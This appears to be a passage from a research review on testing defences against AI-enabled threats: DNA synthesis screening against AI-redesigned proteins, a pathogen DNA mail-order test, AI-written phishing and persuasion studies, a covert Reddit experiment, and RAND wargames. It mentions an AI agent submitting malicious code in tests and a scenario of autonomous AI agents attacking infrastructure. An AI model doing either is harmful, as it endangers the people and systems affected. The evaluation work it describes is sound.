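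The attacker is also less likely to exist already. AI companies sell capable models, but no company sells a more contagious influenza virus, so a laboratory that made one to test a vaccine would create the whole danger itself. Researchers therefore usually test biological defences with substitutes, such as computer files, harmless proteins and harmless viruses, or test one part at a time. Each substitute requires an assumption about how the real thing would behave.

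### How companies screen DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can stop some attacks before any laboratory work begins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, then flags close matches for further review. The company also checks the customer's identity, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible.

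American companies started voluntarily screening nucleic acid orders around the beginning of the century, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), and US guidance still mostly relies on their cooperation. Testers can run sequence files through the screening software alone, or place a real order and see whether the company ships it.

### Redesigned proteins on a computer

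Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence is quite different but it may still fold into the same shape, which largely determines what a protein does. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested whether the software would detect proteins rewritten in this way.

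WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening software. The team never made any of the proteins. Thousands of the variants got past the software, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers then worked with four companies on patches. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

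This kind of test is easy to repeat and can't release any biological material, but a list of sequences that evade the software is hazardous, so researchers sometimes restrict access to their data. The harder problem is that nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins would work, because the researchers had only computer predictions of their structure, and a protein can have nearly the right shape and still not function.

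This makes the 3% hard to interpret. Suppose the patched software screens 1,000 variants and misses 30. If 1 in 10 of those works, three dangerous proteins get through, but if 1 in 1,000 works, the expected number is 0.03 (both rates are invented). The study measured how many variants the software missed, but the danger depends just as much on how many of those would work.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery of the weakness but said it will be a significant challenge to predict which future proteins will be dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes that software should check what a protein can do, whether or not it resembles a known threat, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

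Members of the same team later tested whether the patched tools could recognise redesigned proteins from pieces of their DNA (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They cut 5,505 sequences, mostly redesigned proteins, into about 700,000 pieces, and also cut up 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Two of the four tools performed well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

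These results are encouraging, but to isolate the effect of cutting up the DNA, the researchers only used redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole. The test therefore provides little evidence about the variants that had already escaped the software. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use screening software, and the paper doesn't identify which tool did well. The researchers acknowledge that the tools would become ineffective if AI learned to design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

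### Harmless proteins as surrogates

Researchers can test whether redesigned proteins work by making harmless ones in place of hazardous ones. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) had AI redesign harmless proteins, then made the new versions in a laboratory and checked whether they still worked (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*).

Many redesigned proteins had the right predicted structure, but that did not guarantee they worked. Ikonomova and colleagues conclude that current design tools can't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stays active and escapes the screening software. They add that checking the designs takes a lot of time, skill and money, which would also slow an attacker.

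This is the best available answer to the main objection to the computer study, and it suggests that the original weakness was less severe than the number of missed variants made it seem. But "not reliably" still allows for occasional success, and an attacker needs only one design that works. If testers make 100 redesigned proteins and none of them works, the true success rate could still be about 3%, by the formula for clean runs.

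Another limitation is that the result applies to dangerous proteins only if they are about as hard to redesign as the safe ones. Proteins differ in how much change they tolerate, so a toxin could be easier or harder to redesign. Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by testing many kinds of safe protein, but to confirm it directly they would have to make redesigned toxins.

### Ordering pieces of a pandemic virus

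Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT tested the companies themselves by ordering pieces of DNA from 38 of them (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*). The pieces came from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and from the gene for ricin, a poison. The buyer used a false name, had no relevant publications and gave the address of an organisation with no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the FBI had approved the experiment.

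Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had noticed the ricin, and it shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

Edison and colleagues ordered and assembled harmless counterparts of the dangerous pieces, and never put the dangerous pieces themselves together. The counterparts behave the same way in the laboratory but can't produce viral proteins. They are a convincing substitute for testing assembly, because joining DNA depends very little on what the finished DNA would do. The team did not test the more difficult step of producing an infectious virus from the DNA. They think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related strains have left people partly immune.

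The claim in the first public accounts was stronger than the one in the later paper. In 2024, the researchers wrote that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 "failed to reject lightly disguised orders", in a passage reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In the 2026 paper, they acknowledge that, for most companies, they couldn't tell whether the software had missed the sequences or the company had noticed them and decided to ship them anyway.

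The two failures need different repairs. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, told the researchers that their systems had detected the sequences. The companies shipped them anyway because US law controls the complete DNA of such a virus but not the individual pieces, which are harmless by themselves. They also could not see what a customer was buying elsewhere, and some said that demanding proof of authorisation would lose them customers to less careful rivals. Better software would not have changed these companies' decisions. Edison and colleagues accept much of this defence and want the law to cover the pieces and require regular tests of the companies.

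They also retested eight American companies outside the consortium by ordering undisguised pieces of the influenza virus, and all eight shipped them. The researchers had understood from law enforcement that someone would have spoken to each company by then, but they don't report confirming this, so the result may partly reflect companies not having been warned. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes a later, informal order for a short piece of the Ebola virus's DNA, which a company sent to a shared office without asking any questions. This is only one order, but it is consistent with the retest.

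None of the 38 companies was in China, where suppliers have an estimated 40% of the world market. The experiment is three years old, and some operators of screening systems said afterwards that they would update their systems. Edison and colleagues report that more companies serving French researchers began screening after France publicised its own, stricter rules in 2024.

### When the parts work and the whole fails

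A component test examines one part of a defence by itself. For example, *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how four developers of screening tools built a shared set of test sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. With a shared set, a company can compare tools before buying one, and nobody has to order or make anything. The developers first had to agree on the right answers, which was difficult because official definitions of a dangerous sequence are ambiguous.

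A tester who concludes from such a test that the whole defence works is assuming that the parts around the tested component work too. That assumption was wrong at several companies in the mail-order experiment, where the software worked and would have passed a component test, but the companies still shipped the DNA.

A defence that looks hopeless at one step may be adequate if a later step stops most attackers. An attacker who gets past screening still has to produce a working virus, which probably takes skill, equipment and time. Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the overall chance of success only if every rate is for the same attacker. Esvelt's orders came from specialists who knew how screening works, so their success rate can't be multiplied by that of beginners in a laboratory.

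### Measuring novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work without staging an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

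The trial used a harmless virus that made cells glow green. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

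| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated AI's effect, and they also overestimated how many people would succeed without it. So few participants finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

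Partial progress suggests that AI helped slightly. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks, and used it to estimate a benefit of about 1.4-fold per task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. As on AISI's cyber ranges, counting only complete successes would have left out most of the information.

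The models often gave participants wrong sequences or materials for the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Skills such as keeping cells free of contamination are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

The harmless virus is a good surrogate to the extent that a dangerous one requires the same hands-on skills. The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and put the steps together. In other respects the trial may have been harder, because participants could study only during the sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help. The participants were beginners, so the result may not apply to trained biologists,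 who can spot a model's mistakes.

As of late 2026, the study's largest limitation is the age of its models. Participants began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Repeating the study with newer models would need many more participants, or easier tasks, to give a clearer answer. This would be expensive but would not require a dangerous virus.

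### The gain-of-function dispute

Biologists argued about a version of this circularity long before AI models could help with laboratory work. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In the most controversial case, researchers created a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes six years of debate before the US government issued new rules in December 2017 for deciding whether to fund such work.

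The case for these experiments resembles the case for running a capable attacker model. The dangerous virus may evolve naturally anyway. If scientists know which changes would let a bird virus spread between people, they can look for those changes in wild birds and prepare vaccines earlier. They can also check whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against it. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists argue that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

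Opponents reply that the experiment may cause the pandemic it was meant to prevent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (2020) argues that the risk of an accidental release is unacceptably high. Another objection is scientific: a virus in nature may evolve differently from the one made in the laboratory, in which case researchers would have taken the risk to prepare for the wrong virus.

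The two sides have trouble convincing each other because small changes in the assumed figures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a virus, and that a release has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The expected loss is 500 lives. Suppose also that a natural pandemic of the same size is certain to come. The experiment would break even if its findings reduced the natural pandemic's death toll by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure well how likely a release is, or how likely it is to cause a pandemic. To show from the record alone that the chance of a release is below 1 in 10,000, laboratories would need about 30,000 similar experiments without a release.

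Publication creates another risk, which outlasts the experiment. In 2005, scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from samples of frozen lung tissue. Nelson, in *Engineered Pathogens*, says the work gave valuable insight into the virus's biology, but notes that the complete genome is now freely available online. Esvelt's team based its DNA orders on that genome. Research meant to help people understand a past pandemic also added to what DNA companies now have to screen for.

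Two Canadian researchers recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, and published their method in 2018. Smallpox has not occurred in nature for decades, though two laboratories still keep the virus.

US policy has now moved toward the opponents' position. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July and released on 28 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines, treatments or detection, and recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such work, welcomes the policy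 and expects it to rule out both the bird flu experiments and another reconstruction of the 1918 virus.

The definition includes the most direct tests of several medical defences. To find out whether a vaccine would stop a more capable virus, a laboratory might have to make a virus that the vaccine may not stop, and that work would generally not be eligible for funding under the policy. ASPR, the US agency responsible for health emergencies, stresses that developing vaccines and treatments remains legal. Research with only the potential to lead to one of the seven outcomes can be funded if an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. That body should normally decide within 90 days, and agencies can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

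The policy's strictness will depend on how officials interpret "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work stays in force until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the reviews. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, has kept the projects it identified on hold.

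The ban applies only to federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation on a US list of concern is involved. Researchers can therefore keep testing screening software with redesigned sequences, but the policy applies once they propose to make a dangerous organism from a computer's design.

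## How can defences that consist of people be tested?

Many of society's defences depend on human judgement. A clerk questions an odd payment, a reviewer refuses suspicious code, or a voter discounts a rumour. Testers can't copy the clerk into a test network as they could a server, and the clerk's decision depends on how busy the day is, how the boss usually writes and whether a trick seems likely. If the testers announce the test, the clerk will be on guard and may do better than on an ordinary day, so they have to deceive someone to make the test realistic.

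Deception has drawbacks even when the test goes to plan. People who learn that they were fooled may feel humiliated or start ignoring genuine messages. They also remember the attack, so testers can't reset them and run it again as they would on a cyber range. The open-source reviewer who refused an AI agent's malicious code during AISI's tests in July 2026 was tested this way by accident and without consent.

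### Phishing real employees

Employers already send their staff simulated phishing emails, so researchers can measure real behaviour without adding a new kind of deception. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used an awareness campaign that reached 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Software searched the web for each email address, and small open-weight models turned the results into a profile and then a personal email, for about $0.03 per email.

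About 10% of the people who were sent these emails clicked the link. The rate was 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each personal email got the highest rate, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who clicked less. Among staff with public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the generic AI email. Personalisation raised the click rate by roughly half compared with these groups, which had only about 100 people each.

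A smaller experiment found no difference between AI and human attackers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of participants clicked on emails from human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 12% on control emails. With 101 people in four groups, the true rate behind each 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The Braunschweig experiment also used models much weaker than the best available, so its result is a poor guide to what a current frontier model could do.

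### Does training make people harder to fool?

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent everyone about one simulated phishing email a month. Anyone who clicked saw a lesson on spotting phishing, except in the control group, where they saw an ordinary error page.

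On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Without a control group, an employer that sent easier-to-spot emails later in the year could have mistaken the drop in clicks for an effect of its training.

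The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may already have been more careful. An earlier 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found no benefit from this kind of training and some signs that it made people more likely to click.

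### AI against expert persuaders

For voters, the threat is persuasion, which researchers can study with people who have agreed to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI, the University of Oxford and others, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

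The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the length and speed of a debater's writing.

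Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered less. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). This is the study's closest test of whether voters can discount a rumour, and participants did badly on it.

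When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, however, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also volunteered for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, far more attention than most people give a stranger's political message.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

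Researchers at the University of Zurich thought experiments on paid volunteers could not settle whether AI can change people's views, because volunteers know someone is observing them. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

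From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used AI to write replies to 1,061 posts and published them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier comments. These replies received a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI replies without personal details and 3% for ordinary users' comments.

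Three features of the study weaken its comparison between AI and people. The team excluded every post that its author later deleted, which left 478. It had the AI write 16 drafts of each reply and published only the one that a model judged best. It also didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. But it did randomly assign whether replies used personal details, so the finding that those details added little is more reliable.

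The forum's moderators learned of the experiment afterwards. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

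Critics objected that the users had never consented and that the experiment had manipulated them with lies about painful experiences. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University that studies online communities, added that the forum works only if people trust that they are arguing with other people, and that the experiment gave them a reason to lose that trust. The test therefore damaged the defence it was meant to study, and would have done so even if every comment had been harmless.

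The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the recommendations were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish the full results, which removed much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception. The university promised to review research more strictly and, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

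The claim that disclosure would have made the study impossible is doubtful. Telling users which comments came from AI would have ruined it, but the team could have asked the moderators first and announced that some comments over the coming months would be part of an experiment. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them in advance. The chance that they would have refused this study was a poor reason not to ask.

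### What participants can know without spoiling the test

Researchers can test people without deceiving them, as Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) did in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, had a model write phishing emails from these details, and told the participants that every email was fake. A covert test would have involved sending deceptive emails that named colleagues and shared projects to real workplaces. With each added level of personal detail, the odds that a participant chose "open the link" rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the least to the most detailed emails. This design can show which emails are more convincing, but not how many people would click when busy at work.

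Participants can also agree to a study without learning the fact that would spoil it. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), volunteers signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and got phishing emails instead. Participants in the persuasion study consented to the conversations without knowing who or what they were talking to.

At Braunschweig, an elected staff council approved the phishing exercises on employees' behalf, and individuals could not opt out. The university told everyone that an exercise was coming but not exactly when, and explained it afterwards (debriefing). The warning probably reduced the number of clicks, so the measured rates understate how often unwarned staff would click. Debriefing can correct a false belief and reassure people who clicked, but it comes too late for anyone who would have refused to take part.

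| Experiment | What participants knew beforehand | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | Every email was fake | What people say they would do |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | It was a study, but not whether the persuader was an AI | Change in opinion, and donations |
| Czybik and colleagues | A phishing exercise was coming | Clicks at work |
| Ho and colleagues | The employer ran such exercises from time to time | Clicks at work |
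| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Nothing | Deltas on a public forum |

Small real stakes can restore some of the realism that a test loses when participants consent to it. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave away real money, so they were not just being polite to a researcher. But donating up to £1 to a well-known charity is very different from approving a large payment to a criminal.

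### Simulated populations

If language models could stand in for the people under attack, testers would not have to deceive anyone. Researchers describe a person to a model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an early success from 2023, in which GPT-3 was given backstories from real survey participants and reproduced how answers varied between demographic groups.

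Later evidence is less encouraging. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulated averages can resemble human ones even when the spread of answers, the differences between groups and the relationships between variables are wrong. Failures also vary with the model and the set-up. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving a model a richer description of a person still doesn't make it answer like that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' choices differed significantly from people's in a game where players guess an opponent's next move, a skill that matters when someone is trying to trick you.

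The San Diego trial shows why a simulated workforce needs more than the right average click rate. The click rate across all the trial's emails was about 13%. If every employee had been equally easy to fool, about 65% would have clicked at least once in eight months. If the same small group had clicked every time, only 13% would have. In fact 56% did, so an employer could not solve the problem by retraining a few careless people. A simulated workforce with the right average could have suggested that this would work or that it wouldn't.

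Researchers could check simulated employees against records from past phishing exercises without any new deception. But those records cover only the attackers of the time, so they can't show whether simulated employees would respond to a stronger attacker as real ones would. Simulated employees are more useful for choosing which messages to try on a small group of consenting volunteers.

An accurate simulation would also be dangerous, since an attacker could use it to rehearse attacks. Similarly, AISI doesn't share most of the transcripts from the persuasion study because, combined with the data on who changed their mind, they could help someone train a more persuasive model.

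### Fooling a person and fooling an institution

Nearly all of these experiments measure individual susceptibility, or how easily an attacker can mislead one person. Institutional resistance, the organisation's ability to avoid serious harm after someone has been misled, depends heavily on procedures. For example, a bank may require a second employee to approve large payments, or require the clerk to call the customer back on a number already on file.

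The difference matters because large organisations can't prevent every mistake. If each of 50 employees has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Reducing each person's chance by 1.7 points, as training did in San Diego, lowers this only to 98.7%. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider awareness less reliable than technical limits on the damage, such as giving each account access only to what its owner needs.

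A second approval helps to the extent that the second person judges independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudulent request fools the first clerk 10% of the time. If it fools the second equally often and independently, 1% of such requests get through. If the second clerk trusts the first and approves 80% of the fraudulent requests the first let through, 8% get through, which is only slightly better than having one clerk. None of the experiments described here measured which case is closer to the truth, or whether an AI that wrote to both clerks could make them err on the same requests.

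Testers could find this out with less deception than a full attack requires. The first clerk could agree to pass on a fake request, so only the second clerk would be unaware of the test. A block on the payment system would stop any money from moving. Like a "leg-up" in a bank test, this test assumes the attacker has already fooled one person.

The best evidence on institutional resistance comes from Lain and colleagues, who let employees report suspicious emails to protect everyone else. The reports allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was acceptable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Having many recipients helps the defender, because even if each has only a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 92%.

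AI could weaken this defence by sending everyone a different email, so that one person's report would be less help in finding the rest. In Francia and colleagues' survey, as the emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click chose to report them less often and delete them more often. An employee who deletes a phishing email avoids the attack but doesn't alert the security team to it.

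A society's resistance to a false rumour depends partly on journalists, election officials and online platforms, and on how quickly they react to one another. Experiments on individual conversations leave these groups out, but researchers can include them in games about influence campaigns.

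## What can wargames and tabletop exercises establish?

Testers can invite ministers, police chiefs and election officials to act out a crisis together, since a test network can't reproduce how these people would behave. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a described crisis, and nobody carries out an attack. In a wargame, players make decisions against an opponent or a scenario and see the consequences. The two overlap, and RAND uses both "game" and "exercise" for the same two-hour sessions.

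### How a game is built

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They follow the simple Day After format, which RAND had already used for crises over nuclear proliferation and, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, for attacks on information systems.

The designers begin with a scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The designers then assign roles. Between 10 and 16 participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of a post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who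 has held it.

An expert briefs the players on invented intelligence reports and answers their questions, so the designers control what the players know and when. The players then advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have since spread around the world. The players then make a new recommendation.

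Many wargames also need adjudication, a way to decide what each move achieves. Designers can write fixed rules or appoint an expert as umpire, while in a live exercise much of the result can be observed on the computers under attack. RAND's designers write both turns in advance, so a group would face the same disaster in the second turn however good its advice was in the first. RAND's games can therefore show what officials would want to do, but not whether it would work.

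Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report. The report lists the questions that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished somebody had written.

### An assumption in place of the attacker

No AI model attacks anything in these games, so they can't lead to a break-in at an uninvolved company. But they also produce no evidence about what an AI attacker can do, because the designers decide that beforehand. RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames*, which covers military equipment unfamiliar to most players, advises designers to explain the equipment's effects and the consequences of using it. Designers can base such explanations on trials if the equipment exists, but they have to guess what a future AI attacker could do.

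Suppose that in a tabletop exercise, a water company takes six hours to find someone with the authority to disconnect its pumps from the network (all numbers are invented). The company wins if the designer assumes that the attacker needs 48 hours to reach the pumps, but loses if the designer assumes two hours. The outcome reflects only the designer's assumption, but the six-hour delay is real information about the company, provided that the players are the people who would make the decision in an actual attack.

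Designers can make better assumptions about the attacker's speed by using results from tests on isolated networks. Those results vary widely. One model needed just over 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours on AISI's hardened range. The networks were too different for a fair comparison, but a company could play the same scenario at both speeds and see whether its plan works.

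The same limit applies to RAND's games about biology, in which nobody had to make a virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. They couldn't settle this by playing, because the scenario assumed that AI had already designed a working virus.

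The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation depends less on the designers' assumption, since early warning would help against a natural virus too. Players in the Robot Insurgency games also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was attacking. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

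### A foreign campaign against a divided country

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026 about how a foreign government could exploit public anger about AI. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated influence campaign that plays on Americans' worries about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

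The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and the players concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak or too slow. Some of this difficulty arose because the designers chose how much evidence to release, so the games can't show how long real investigators would take.

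Wargames help to show why attribution matters. In the Robot Insurgency games, when players suspected China, they wanted to mobilise against a possible attack on Taiwan, but if AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government would find it very hard to do both at once. This conflict is a more useful result than the observation that attribution is slow, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

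The players in the Societal Warfare games also found that state and local officials might face the attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. RAND doesn't list any state or local officials among the players, so this may be largely a federal view. RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026) describes a wargame with a more suitable design, WEST ROOK 2025. State and local officials from California worked with federal partners to set priorities in a large emergency, although the subject was war between major powers.

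The players concluded that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This is plausible, but it is the weakest of the findings. The players were discussing how other people would react, in a story where the campaign was already set to cause unrest. Persuasion experiments can provide better evidence because they measure changes in real people's opinions.

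RAND's recommendations include naming a clear lead for campaigns that cross state lines and supporting worker retraining to build public trust. The games support the first recommendation much better than the second, because players can discover during a game that they don't know who is in charge. A game can't show whether retraining would make angry people less receptive to propaganda.

### Exercises for those who would have to respond

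On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first US federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents to include private companies. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part. They worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it.

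The exercise focused mainly on attacks against AI systems. Participants told Axios that these attacks would require a different response from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). CISA used the exercise to prepare a manual on cooperation during AI incidents, and planned a second exercise with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

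Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together* reports that the exercise also helped CISA identify the right people to contact at the companies. But by May 2026, after large staff cuts at CISA, companies were finding it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, according to an industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Contacts go out of date, so an agency that found them through an exercise in 2024 would have to repeat it to be sure the contacts were still right.

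Later exercises have put the AI on the attacking side. In April 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy's AI attacked Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says the participants had to identify existing AI tools that would help.

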